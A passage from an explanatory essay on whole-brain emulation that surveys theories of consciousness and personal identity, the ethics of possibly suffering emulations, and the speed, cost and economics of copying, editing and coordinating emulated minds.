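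A fair test would need at least two independent reconstructions of the same animal, and the resulting models should each resemble that animal more than any other. To test memory directly, researchers could teach one fly to avoid one odour and a second fly to avoid another, then scan both. Each model should avoid the odour its fly was taught to avoid, without further training. Success would show that one simple, recent memory had survived the scan, but the animal's other memories could still be missing.

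## Judging whether the emulation has a mind and whose it is

Even if an emulation behaved exactly like the person whose brain was scanned, it might not be conscious, and it might not be the same person. To be conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, is for there to be "something it is like to be" the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists consciousness and personal identity as levels 6b and 6c, separate from the ability to fill a human role.

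Only behaviour bears directly on how capable an emulation is. An emulated engineer that produces the same designs as the original is just as useful to an employer, whether or not it feels anything. If consciousness contributed something to the engineer's thinking that a program could not reproduce, the emulation's designs would be worse than the original's, and testers would see the difference.

If emulations entirely replaced biological humans, what became of humanity would depend on whether the emulations were conscious and whether they were the same people who were scanned. If both were true, humanity would have changed its form. If the emulations were conscious but were new people, everyone who entered the scanner would have died, though humanity might still continue, as it does through children. If none of them were conscious, nobody would be left. Whether humanity continues therefore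 depends more on consciousness than on identity, although identity matters most to a person deciding whether to enter the scanner.

### Functionalism and the replacement of neurons

Functionalists think that a mind depends on what its parts do and how they affect one another, not on what they are made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends a version of this view, arguing that any two systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail to determine their behaviour, have the same experiences. That organisation consists of the number of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. Under the strict definition, an emulation follows the same rules as the brain, so if Chalmers is right, an accurate enough emulation would feel what the person felt.

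His "fading qualia" argument starts by supposing the opposite. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person's brain has the same organisation but no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The person's behaviour would never change.
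3. Somewhere along the way, experience would have to disappear, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it faded, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see faint pink while sincerely reporting bright red. He would be rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he felt.
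6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so experience probably does not disappear, and the silicon copy is conscious.

Chalmers calls this an argument from plausibility, not a proof. He acknowledges that some patients with brain damage insist they can see when they are blind, but says their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. The philosopher John Searle suggested in 1992 that the patient receiving the chips might know the truth, and listen in horror as his voice reported a red object he could no longer see. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could hold this new belief, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the replaced neurons did.

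In Moravec's surgical version, the patient tests each replacement by switching between the neurons and their model. An accurate model would make him report no difference even if his experience had changed, so the test can't rule out such a change. Chalmers uses a similar switch in a second argument, "dancing qualia", in which a patient's experience would flip between red and blue without his noticing. He admits that the experiment would be pointless, because everyone already knows the patient would report no change.

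Chalmers thinks such an unnoticed change is too strange to be possible. Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, arguing that it is not absurd for introspection to miss a real change if the new circuit sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. Mogensen (2025) writes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers once considered dancing qualia the stronger argument but now prefers fading qualia.

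Mogensen also reports an objection from the philosopher Ned Block. Joe's ability to examine his own experience has failed completely, so it is natural to say that he is malfunctioning. To call Joe healthy, Chalmers must assume that health depends only on functional organisation, which is close to what he set out to prove.

Mogensen's own reply is that experience might neither fade nor suddenly vanish. If seeing a basketball game is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and only brain tissue can have that experience, just as only H₂O can be water, then replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that it is still brain activity. No single chip makes the difference, just as removing a single grain doesn't turn a heap of sand into something else. There would then be no definite fact about whether Joe had his usual experience or none at all, which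 is different from his having dim experiences that he believes are vivid.

This response is consistent, but it requires borderline cases of consciousness, and a borderline case of feeling a headache is hard to imagine. Mogensen calls his assumptions plausible but controversial. Functionalism could still be false, even though anyone who rejects it has to accept something strange about Joe.

Even if the argument works for chips, extending it to an ordinary computer takes a further step, because one processor may calculate the states of thousands of neurons in turn. Chalmers covers this case by imagining tiny people in place of the chips, who gradually take over one another's jobs until one of them does all the work and keeps written records of every neuron's state. He thinks the experience would survive and would belong to the whole system, not to the worker. Many people who accept the argument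 for chips will hesitate to accept this extension of it.

### Searle and the water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) considered something very like whole-brain emulation. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the man answers questions as well as a native speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

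One reply was that the program should simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by giving the man a set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the right answers come out at the end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so the program is "simulating the wrong things about the brain". It copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states. Searle's answer to anyone who thinks the man and the pipes together understand Chinese is that the man could run all the pipes in his imagination, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese.

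The best answer is that we can infer little about the system from the man's ignorance, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. If he simulated the pipes in his head, his brain would support a second process whose knowledge he might be unable to access. The example also understates the work involved. If 1.7 × 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second, a man turning one valve a second would need more than five million years to work through one second of brain activity. People's intuitions about such a system are not very reliable, since, as Chalmers points out, it seems just as unlikely that a mass of neurons could be conscious.

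Searle accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think, and he called it an empirical question which materials could provide those powers. But he never identified them, so nobody can check whether a given computer has them.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory locates consciousness in a system's physical causes and effects. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and being one particular way, and infer what a physical system would need to have them. Φ (phi) measures how far a system's parts shape its past and future states as a whole, beyond what they would do if the system were cut at its weakest link. Under the theory, a group of parts is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping group.

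Φ is a property of the hardware, so Tononi and Koch would judge an emulation by examining the computer's transistors, not the simulated neurons. Because each transistor connects to only a few others, the two suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny units with very low Φ, whatever program it ran. On this theory, a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious, for the same reason that a simulated star does not bend space around the computer.

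In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues worked through small examples in which a simple computer exactly simulates another system, and found that the two differ by integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious as people are if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's, so the material itself doesn't matter. If the theory is right, moving an emulation from ordinary chips to hardware wired like a brain could make it conscious without changing anything it said.

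The main evidence for integrated information theory comes from experiments that send a magnetic pulse into the cortex. When people are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. This is good evidence that consciousness in brains accompanies activity that is both connected and varied. It is much weaker evidence about computers, because other theories can explain the same result and nobody can calculate Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, exactly for a realistic system. The theory also implies that a light sensor attached to a single bit of memory has a trace of experience. Tononi and Koch accept this, but many people would take it as a reason to reject the theory.

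Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, used the gradual replacement of neurons to argue against integrated information theory, though without rejecting it outright. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons with a program on an ordinary computer, the theory implies that he would lose consciousness while still describing what he saw. Its supporters can reply that consciousness may well change suddenly. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone slowly weakened the 200 million fibres between the halves of a brain, one mind would split into two at a definite point. Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, would change smoothly, but at that point each half's value would overtake the whole brain's. Chalmers's objection to sudden changes therefore has less force here, because the theory explains the jump, but it is still hard to accept that the patient would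 report experiences he was not having.

### Seth's biological naturalism

Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He first disputes that a brain's activity can be separated from its material. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by passing through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties signalling to metabolism. If chips cannot do everything neurons do, neurons could not be replaced with chips in the way Chalmers's argument describes.

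The other half of Seth's case is a theory of what experience is for. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, and that perception is its best guess at them. Some predictions are about conditions inside the body, such as temperature and blood pressure, and serve to control them. Seth thinks emotions are perceptions of this kind, and that this is why they feel good or bad. The regulation continues down to single cells, which keep rebuilding the material they are made of. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and Seth finds no level in a living brain at which the material stops mattering and pure computation begins.

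More detail would not solve this problem for an emulation. Its builders could add metabolism to the model, but the simulated metabolism would keep nothing alive. Seth compares this to weather forecasting, where simulated rain doesn't make anything in the computer wet. Functionalists usually answer, as *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* does, that a simulated calculator really does add. Neither comparison settles the matter, because the dispute is about whether simulating consciousness produces it, as with addition, or only represents it, as with rain.

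Even if Seth is right that human experience consists largely of predictions about a living body, it doesn't follow that nothing else could have experiences. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel complains that it is often unclear which property computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. Seth's best reply is that every known conscious being is alive, so his view is no more speculative than functionalism. That is fair, but they all also evolved and have neurons, and the pattern doesn't show which of these features is essential. Seth admits that he may be wrong altogether.

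Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. He suspects that some biological forms of intelligence may be impossible to simulate well enough, but he is willing to count a good enough simulation as intelligent. So even if he is right about consciousness, a superhuman emulation could still exist, though it wouldn't feel anything.

### What behaviour cannot settle

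| View | Is an accurate emulation on an ordinary computer conscious? | Would hardware wired like a brain help? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes | It would make no difference |
| Searle | Not because of its program | Only if it had the brain's causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | No, or not as the person was | Yes, if its physical causal structure were close enough |
| Biological naturalism | No | Probably not, unless it were also in some sense alive |

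If the emulation is accurate, supporters of all four views expect the same behaviour from it. It will say that it is conscious, describe its headaches and object to anyone who doubts it, because the original person would have done so. A better interview or a longer trial would therefore not help to decide between the views.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different physical systems can have the same mental states. That is too optimistic if success means the right behaviour, because an emulation might behave correctly whether or not it has mental states. Success would undermine only the claim that silicon cannot reproduce what neurons do.

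Better evidence could come from people, who can report what they experience while researchers measure or alter their brains. Such experiments might show which features of brain activity disappear whenever consciousness does. But Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, points out that a measure that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

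### One scan and two copies

Suppose engineers scan the brain of a woman called Ada, destroying it in the process, and then run two identical emulations of it. Assume both are conscious. Each wakes up remembering Ada's childhood and the morning she signed the consent form. One starts work in a simulated office while the other goes to a simulated beach, and within minutes they have different memories.

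Many philosophers since John Locke have thought that personal identity depends on psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. Both copies have this link to Ada. But if each were the same person as Ada, they would be the same person as each other, and they are not, since one can be bored while the other is enjoying herself. Defenders of the theory usually add that the chain must not branch. On that view, Ada would have survived if the engineers had run only one copy, but she is dead because they also started another, perhaps in a different country. David Lewis avoided this result by proposing that such cases involve two people all along, who share one body until they separate. On his account, the number of people in a room depends on what happens to them later.

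Those who think identity depends on bodily continuity give a simpler answer. Ada was a living body, or on a narrower version a living brain, and she died in the scanner. The copies are new people with her memories, however many there are. Lienkaemper takes a similar view of herself, saying that she is her body as much as her thoughts. But if surgeons moved Ada's brain into another body, most people would expect her to wake up there. This suggests that the whole body is not essential, and perhaps that the brain matters only because it carries memories and character, which an emulation is designed to preserve.

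Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should stop worrying about identity. Once someone knows all the facts about Ada's body, her memories and the two copies, there is no further fact about which copy is really her. In his view, psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter in ordinary survival, and Ada has them with both copies. She is not identical to either, but Parfit would say her situation is about as good as ordinary survival, because having two successors instead of one can hardly be as bad as death.

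Parfit's view handles the branching case best, but it is hard to live by. If Ada learned before the scan that one copy would be tortured and the other would be happy, she would want to know which one she would be. Parfit answers that she should care about both futures much as she would care about her own. Critics reply that expecting to feel something is different from caring about someone who will feel it, and that this expectation is what people fear losing in death.

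| What happens to Ada | Psychological continuity without branching | Bodily continuity | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan destroys her brain; one copy runs | She survives as the copy | She dies | About as good as survival |
| Scan destroys her brain; two copies run | She dies | She dies | About as good as survival |
| Scan leaves her unharmed; one copy runs | Both have a claim, so her body usually serves as the tie-breaker | She survives in her own body | Both have what matters |
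| Chips slowly replace her neurons | She survives | Disputed | About as good as survival |

The bodily view looks stronger if the scan is harmless, because Ada would still be sitting in the chair, and few people in her place would agree to die because a copy was running. A destructive scan would kill Ada but produce the same copy. If the copy is not Ada when she survives the scan, it seems odd that killing her could make it Ada.

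Gradual replacement avoids the rivalry, since there is only ever one candidate and Ada's conscious life need not be interrupted. Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* that a person whose brain is replaced at 1% a month would survive each month, and so would survive the whole process. Unlike the fading qualia argument, this one relies on adding up small steps, and many small changes can make a large difference. Bodily continuity depends on the surgery. If the chips stay inside Ada's living head, her body survives with an artificial brain. In Moravec's version, the program runs outside her, and her body dies at the end.

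The slow and fast methods could produce exactly the same program. Chalmers took this as a reason for optimism about quick scanning, since it seems strange that survival should depend on speed. Someone who thinks survival requires bodily continuity can instead conclude that the slow method also kills, only less noticeably. The question is practical for the first emulations, because every known way of scanning a brain at the necessary resolution destroys it.

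Some emulations might not be a continuation of any existing person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, built by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. If Emma were conscious, she would be a new person on all three views.

### Emulations that might suffer

In Bradley and Saad's hypothetical case, Emma's early versions are barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles a dream or psychosis, and she thinks clearly only after about another million years of trial and error. The figures are invented, but builders would probably have to run many faulty models before a good one. A faulty model might be in pain but unable to show it through speech or movement. A partial model might have the circuits that produce fear but lack those that normally calm it.

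Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. Suppose a team runs 10,000 versions of a mouse model, and there is a 1% chance that such models can suffer. The expected number that can suffer is 100. But because the versions are so alike, most likely none of them can suffer, and there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 can.

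In a 2014 paper, *Ethics of brain emulations*, Anders Sandberg, co-author of the roadmap, proposed that researchers should, as a precaution, assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A laboratory would need as good a reason to hurt an emulated mouse as to hurt a real one, and could apply its existing rules for animal experiments. It could also prevent pain in new ways, such as by blocking activity in the model's pain pathways.

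The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require solving the problem of consciousness first. It works less well for the faulty models that cause the most concern. A badly wired mouse emulation might suffer in ways that no real mouse does, or might feel nothing, and researchers can't tell which by comparing it with a healthy animal. Blocking pain also changes the model, so researchers could not use the altered model to check whether the emulation responds to injury as the animal would.

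Others may object that the rule is too cautious. If emulated mice feel nothing, restricting experiments on them could prolong experiments on living mice, which can suffer. Seth warns that concern for machines without feelings would draw attention and resources away from people and animals. He also warns that people who get used to ignoring machines that seem to have feelings may become less sensitive to real suffering. By contrast, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a stricter approach, a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. This would stop some of the work that Sandberg would permit under rules.

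For now, Sandberg's rule would change little. Existing fly models cannot learn and mostly lack internal states such as hunger, and laws on animal research place few limits on experiments with real flies. The rule would start to matter with emulations of fish and mice.

Human emulations also raise a problem of consent. Ada could agree before her scan that testers may switch off any faulty version of her. If identity depends on the body, those versions are new people who never agreed. If it depends on psychological continuity without branching, so that one person can't continue as several, her consent might carry over if testers ran only one version, but they would probably need to run many.

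## Getting from one human emulation to superhuman intelligence

A perfect emulation of a person would be exactly as intelligent as that person. An emulated accountant would do accounts as well as the original, make the same kinds of mistakes and find the same mathematics too hard. A more accurate scan would only make the emulation more like the accountant. Superhuman intelligence therefore needs a further step. The four candidates are running the emulation faster, making many copies of it, editing it, and organising the copies so that they act together.

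According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, uses "superintelligence" for any mind that thinks far better than people do about nearly everything that matters. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides it into three forms, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all, just as people can do intellectual work that other animals cannot.

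| Step | What changes | Bostrom's form | What stays human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Each thought takes less time | Speed | Which thoughts the mind can have |
| Copying | More minds work at once | Collective | Each separate mind |
| Editing | The brain model itself | Quality, if the edits succeed | Possibly very little |
| Coordination | How well the copies work together | Collective | Each separate mind |

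### How fast an emulation could run

A detailed brain model advances in steps of 100 microseconds, so a computer must finish each step within 100 microseconds to run the model in real time, and within 100/N microseconds to run it N times faster. A bigger computer can split up the work within a step, but it can't start the next step early, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

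Fitting a human emulation on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would require its builders to reduce the model's memory use. Each chip would then hold about 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them.

| Speed | Time per step | What the computer could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | Update the neurons with plenty of time to spare |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | Update the neurons, with 9 microseconds left for synapses and messages |
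| 10 times | 10 microseconds | Not quite update the neurons |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | Send one message across the network and get a reply |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | Send a signal about 15 metres, at half the speed of light |

About five times real time therefore looks plausible on present chips, but that may be optimistic. If every synapse receives one spike a second and each spike moves 64 bytes, each chip has to move 2.7 terabytes a second at that speed. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second when it reads data in order, but often only 10% to 30% of that when the data are scattered. The builders would have to store the synapses very carefully or delete many of them.

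Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about uploads in 1994, expects much higher speeds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a future economy run by emulations, which he calls "ems". According to the chapter *Variations*, the first ems run at about human speed, but most soon run at 250 to 4,000 times that speed.

Another chapter, *Scales*, explains why he thinks even a million-fold speedup is feasible. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, it would be about a million times faster than the neuron.

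The result depends heavily on what the 10,000 cycles have to cover. Hanson compares them with a neuron's whole 20-millisecond reaction, but a detailed model goes through 200 steps in that time. The result also depends on whether engineers can build an entire computer from the fastest known circuits. Current AI chips complete roughly two billion cycles a second, so each cycle takes more than 300 times as long as in those circuits.

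| Speed-up over a human brain | 10,000 cycles per reaction | 10,000 cycles per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest known circuits | 1.3 million times | 6,700 times |
| Chips with two billion cycles a second | 4,000 times | 20 times |

A thousandfold speed-up is well inside this range, but it needs either much faster circuits or a model that takes fewer steps. It also needs hardware that handles far more neurons at once than an H100, which is slow at this job mainly because it has to work through millions of them. Hanson assumes specialised hardware of this kind.

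Nobody knows how many operations such hardware would have to perform in sequence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it would be surprising if computing whether a neuron fires took well over a thousand transistor switches in a row, but this is a guess about an ideal circuit that nobody has designed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* shows that real systems can be much slower than their circuits. A language model with 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications that take 100 microseconds apiece, needs 20 milliseconds to produce one word or part of a word. In that time, a chip running at two billion cycles a second completes 40 million cycles.

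Messages between chips may be less of an obstacle than the first table suggests. Signals between distant parts of a brain often take several milliseconds to arrive, so messages between the chips that model those parts could take dozens of steps without making the emulation less accurate. At a thousand times human speed, a one-millisecond delay in the brain becomes one microsecond, long enough for a signal to travel 150 metres. The speed of light therefore doesn't rule out running an emulation that fast, though the machine would have to be compact.

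Hanson also assumes that running costs are nearly proportional to speed. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that doubling an emulation's speed doubles the computing power it needs but not the memory. Slowing it down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson estimated that this would happen between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. On present AI chips, memory becomes the main expense at a speed above human speed, because storing the synapses takes most of the chips. An emulation running at a tenth of human speed would need as many chips as one running at five times human speed, unless its synapses could be moved to slower, cheaper storage.

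Energy use is another difference. Twenty thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts. Getting from five times human speed to a thousand takes 200 times as much computation per second, so chips of the same kind would need 2.8 gigawatts, about as much as two or three large power stations produce. Hanson expects emulations to use reversible hardware, which avoids most of the energy loss of ordinary circuits, but nobody has built a large computer that way. In most of the futures simulated in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), emulations use much more energy than a brain, and in some a single emulation uses more than the world's present electricity supply.

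### What extra speed is worth

At five times human speed, an emulation would do a year's thinking in about ten weeks, and at a thousand times, in less than nine hours. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes more extreme examples from Bostrom: at 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

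These examples suit work that consists entirely of thinking. *Superintelligence 6* reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster minds would soon be waiting for slower processes. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes N times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

A drug trial that is half thinking and half waiting for patients to respond would go less than twice as fast, even with N = 1,000. A project that is 99% thinking would go 91 times as fast. Kelly's objection is therefore strong for medicine and much weaker for mathematics or software. Chip design falls somewhere in between, because engineers can simulate a design quickly but have to wait for a factory to make it.

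Whether a fast emulation would be superhumanly intelligent depends partly on the definition. Bostrom would count it if it were fast enough. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so on his view a mind that thinks the same thoughts faster is no more intelligent. Employers and rivals would have reason to care about the speed under either definition.

### Hanson's economy of copied workers

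An emulation can be copied as easily as any other large file, and each copy starts with all the original's skills. Hanson applies ordinary economics to this, assuming that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that brains are too complex to redesign usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks.

Suppose an emulated lawyer costs $10 an hour to run and earns $50. Anyone with a spare computer can make $40 an hour by starting another copy. As more people do this, lawyers' pay falls until it is close to $10 and copying is no longer profitable. For an emulation, $10 is the subsistence wage, because it covers only hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson expects that once 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware.

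Competition would also mean that most wages went to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals, because an employer can train one emulation and then copy it a million times. Short-lived copies that Hanson calls "spurs" would do much of the work, starting in the morning and being ended or retired by the evening. Humans could not live on emulations' wages. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says that all humans would have to retire, though as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer. They would live on investments, and anyone who had none would depend on other people's help.

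The human economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double at least once a month, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. After two years of monthly doubling, it would be about 17 million times its original size. He attributes this growth mainly to factories being able to make workers as quickly as they make machines, rather than to how fast emulations think.

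The estimate of a month or less is based on the time a factory needs to produce its own mass in goods and on the historical trend towards faster growth. Both are weak evidence, because the trend covers only a few eras and a factory's output by weight is a poor guide to how soon it could produce another factory. In a comment on an Econlib post (2016), one reader defended monthly doubling by arguing that emulations need only hardware, electricity, buildings and a network connection. But a modern chip factory takes years to build and equip, so this defence works only if emulations first find much faster ways to build one.

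Others object to the life Hanson describes. He tries to reassure readers by pointing out that nearly all animals, and most humans before the industrial era, also lived near subsistence. A critic at Econlib (2016) replied that such reassurances "consistently backfire". Hanson's better answer is that poor emulations needn't feel hunger, pain or exhaustion, because virtual comforts are cheap. But an emulation that couldn't pay its rent would still have to slow down or stop.

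The reviewer at Bayesian Investor was most doubtful about the book's assumptions on human-level AI, since cheap AI workers would compete with the emulations. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. That is reasonable for a book with so many details, but the basic argument about wages depends only on cheap copies, competition and no effective limit on copying. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation could effectively limit copying, though he thinks it would require a lot of surveillance.

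Adding workers does not always increase results proportionally. *Superintelligence 5* notes that someone who thinks ten times faster can find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. In the discussion below that summary, a reader who had counted major advances on four lists reported that the number per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation, while a researcher who had worked on graphene replied that the easy experiments had already been done. The lists may explain some of the fall, because historians tend to pick a similar number of famous discoveries from each period. But if extra scientists do bring diminishing returns, each extra copy of one scientist should add even less, since the copies all start with the same ideas.

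### What it would cost to run one

Running an emulation on 20,000 H100s, rented at $2 an hour each, would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Different assumptions about memory give a range of roughly $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation running at human speed would cost 200 times as much for the same work. If it ran at five times human speed on the same chips, the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost $8,000, or 40 times the professional's rate.

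AI built from scratch is far cheaper to run than an emulation. At $10 to $30 per million tokens (words or parts of words), a leading model can write a 2,000-word memo for less than ten cents. An emulation running in real time that took three hours to write the same memo would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. The 20,000 chips running the emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needed 8 to 16 chips.

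There would also be very few emulations. The *AI 2027* forecast implied that the world would have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together they could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. The economy Hanson describes couldn't start at these prices, because nobody would pay $40,000 an hour to run a copy of a lawyer who charges $200 an hour.

Cheaper hardware would change this, though how soon depends on how fast prices fall.

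| Cost per hour, in real time | Years if prices halve every 2 years | Years if prices halve every 4 years | What the emulation could compete with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0 | 0 | No ordinary worker |
| $200 | 15 | 31 | A senior professional |
| $10 | 24 | 48 | Many workers in rich countries |
| $1 | 31 | 61 | Most paid workers in the world |

The slower column may be more realistic, because memory is the main expense and has improved more slowly than processing. If emulations ran at five times human speed on the same chips, each date would come about five years earlier in the faster column and nine years earlier in the slower one. Cheaper chips would help emulations compete with people, but not with AI built from scratch, which would become cheaper too.

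Builders could close some of that gap by training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. This simulation could be much cheaper to run. It might imitate a few seconds of the emulation's behaviour well, since builders could train it on the activity of every neuron in the emulation. To learn how the person's beliefs and habits change over years, it might need training data from years of the emulation's experience, and each year would cost $350 million to run in real time.

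The hardware for the first emulation could be expensive or very cheap, depending on whether computing power or an understanding of the brain arrives last. Sandberg assumes that an emulation becomes competitive with people when its hardware costs roughly a million dollars. In his model, if computing power arrives last, a million dollars buys enough hardware for at most one emulation, and sometimes only a thousandth of what one needs. If understanding the brain takes longest, chips may by then be so cheap that a million dollars buys enough for hundreds of emulations, and in extreme cases billions. Copying emulations would then transform the economy almost at once. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses, so the contrast between the two cases is more useful than the numbers.

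### Editing a brain nobody fully understands

Improving an emulation is harder than copying it, because the builders may not know why its circuits work. They could still try crude changes, such as raising or lowering the effect of a neuromodulator, changing how easily one type of synapse strengthens, or imitating a drug's effects on the brain without its effects on the liver. They could also try to add neurons to a region. Unlike a surgeon, they could change every synapse of one type at once and undo the change exactly.

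Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes searching for improvements by trial and error. Experimenters would make thousands or millions of copies of an emulation, give each a different education or alteration, test them all, and start the next round from the best. He expects most alterations to the software to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to help. Experimenters would have to delete the failed copies or leave them switched off, which is a serious moral problem if the copies are conscious.

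Testing alterations to an emulation would also be extremely expensive at first. At $40,000 an hour, a one-day test in real time would cost nearly $1 million, and a million tests would cost almost $1 trillion. At $1 an hour, a million tests would cost $24 million. But one-day tests would miss some of the worst side effects, such as damage to memory or personality that develops over several years.

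Brain chemistry gives some reason to think the search could succeed. Antidepressants can change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories. Some studies link a difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to small differences in how people think. A simple change can therefore alter thought throughout the brain without anyone redesigning the wiring. An emulation would let experimenters try many changes that no drug can make.

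The same facts also count against it. Most large chemical changes make people think worse, and no known drug turns an ordinary person into a genius. If a brain is this sensitive to its chemistry, a change that improves concentration might easily damage judgement or sleep. A slightly inaccurate emulation might also be abnormal from the start, and experimenters could mistake fixing a modelling error for increasing intelligence. So the evidence shows that brains are easy to alter, but not that small alterations can produce large improvements.

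Hanson doubts that emulations can be improved much. He expects them to enlarge or shrink some brain regions and to weaken some inclinations, such as those towards art or parenting, but thinks the brain's complexity will prevent a thorough redesign. In *Variations*, early tweaks come quickly, but later progress is slow and may add little value. Bostrom sees more room for improvement above the human level. He calls humans the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because the first species to reach that level had no need to be cleverer. He also points out that evolution, a process without understanding, greatly increased intelligence between the ancestors of apes and modern humans.

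Bostrom's argument gives good reason to think that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone could create them by editing an adult brain. Evolution changed how brains grow, and each new brain then wired itself during childhood. Neurons added to an adult emulation would need useful connections, and the emulation would have to learn to use the new neurons. That would require accurate rules of plasticity, which are among the least understood parts of the model.

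Editing is still the only one of the four steps that could directly produce a quality superintelligence. Bostrom thinks some problems may need one because their parts depend on each other too heavily for a group to divide them up and check the pieces separately. He suggests some scientific breakthroughs and much of philosophy as possible examples. A thousand copies of a good philosopher might write many good papers on free will without getting closer to an answer.

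### Copies that act as one

Large organisations waste much of their effort on supervision and internal disputes, because their members want different things. Bostrom suggests that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, could avoid this waste. Carl Shulman gave a seminar called *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* at Oxford in January 2010, and later worked out the idea for emulations. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

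His argument has four steps:

1. An emulation's operators could save its state when it is rested and alert. For each short task, they could start a copy from that state and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times.
2. Copies that accept deletion make the method practical. Some people might accept it because they agree with Parfit about survival, or because they care more about a cause than about themselves.
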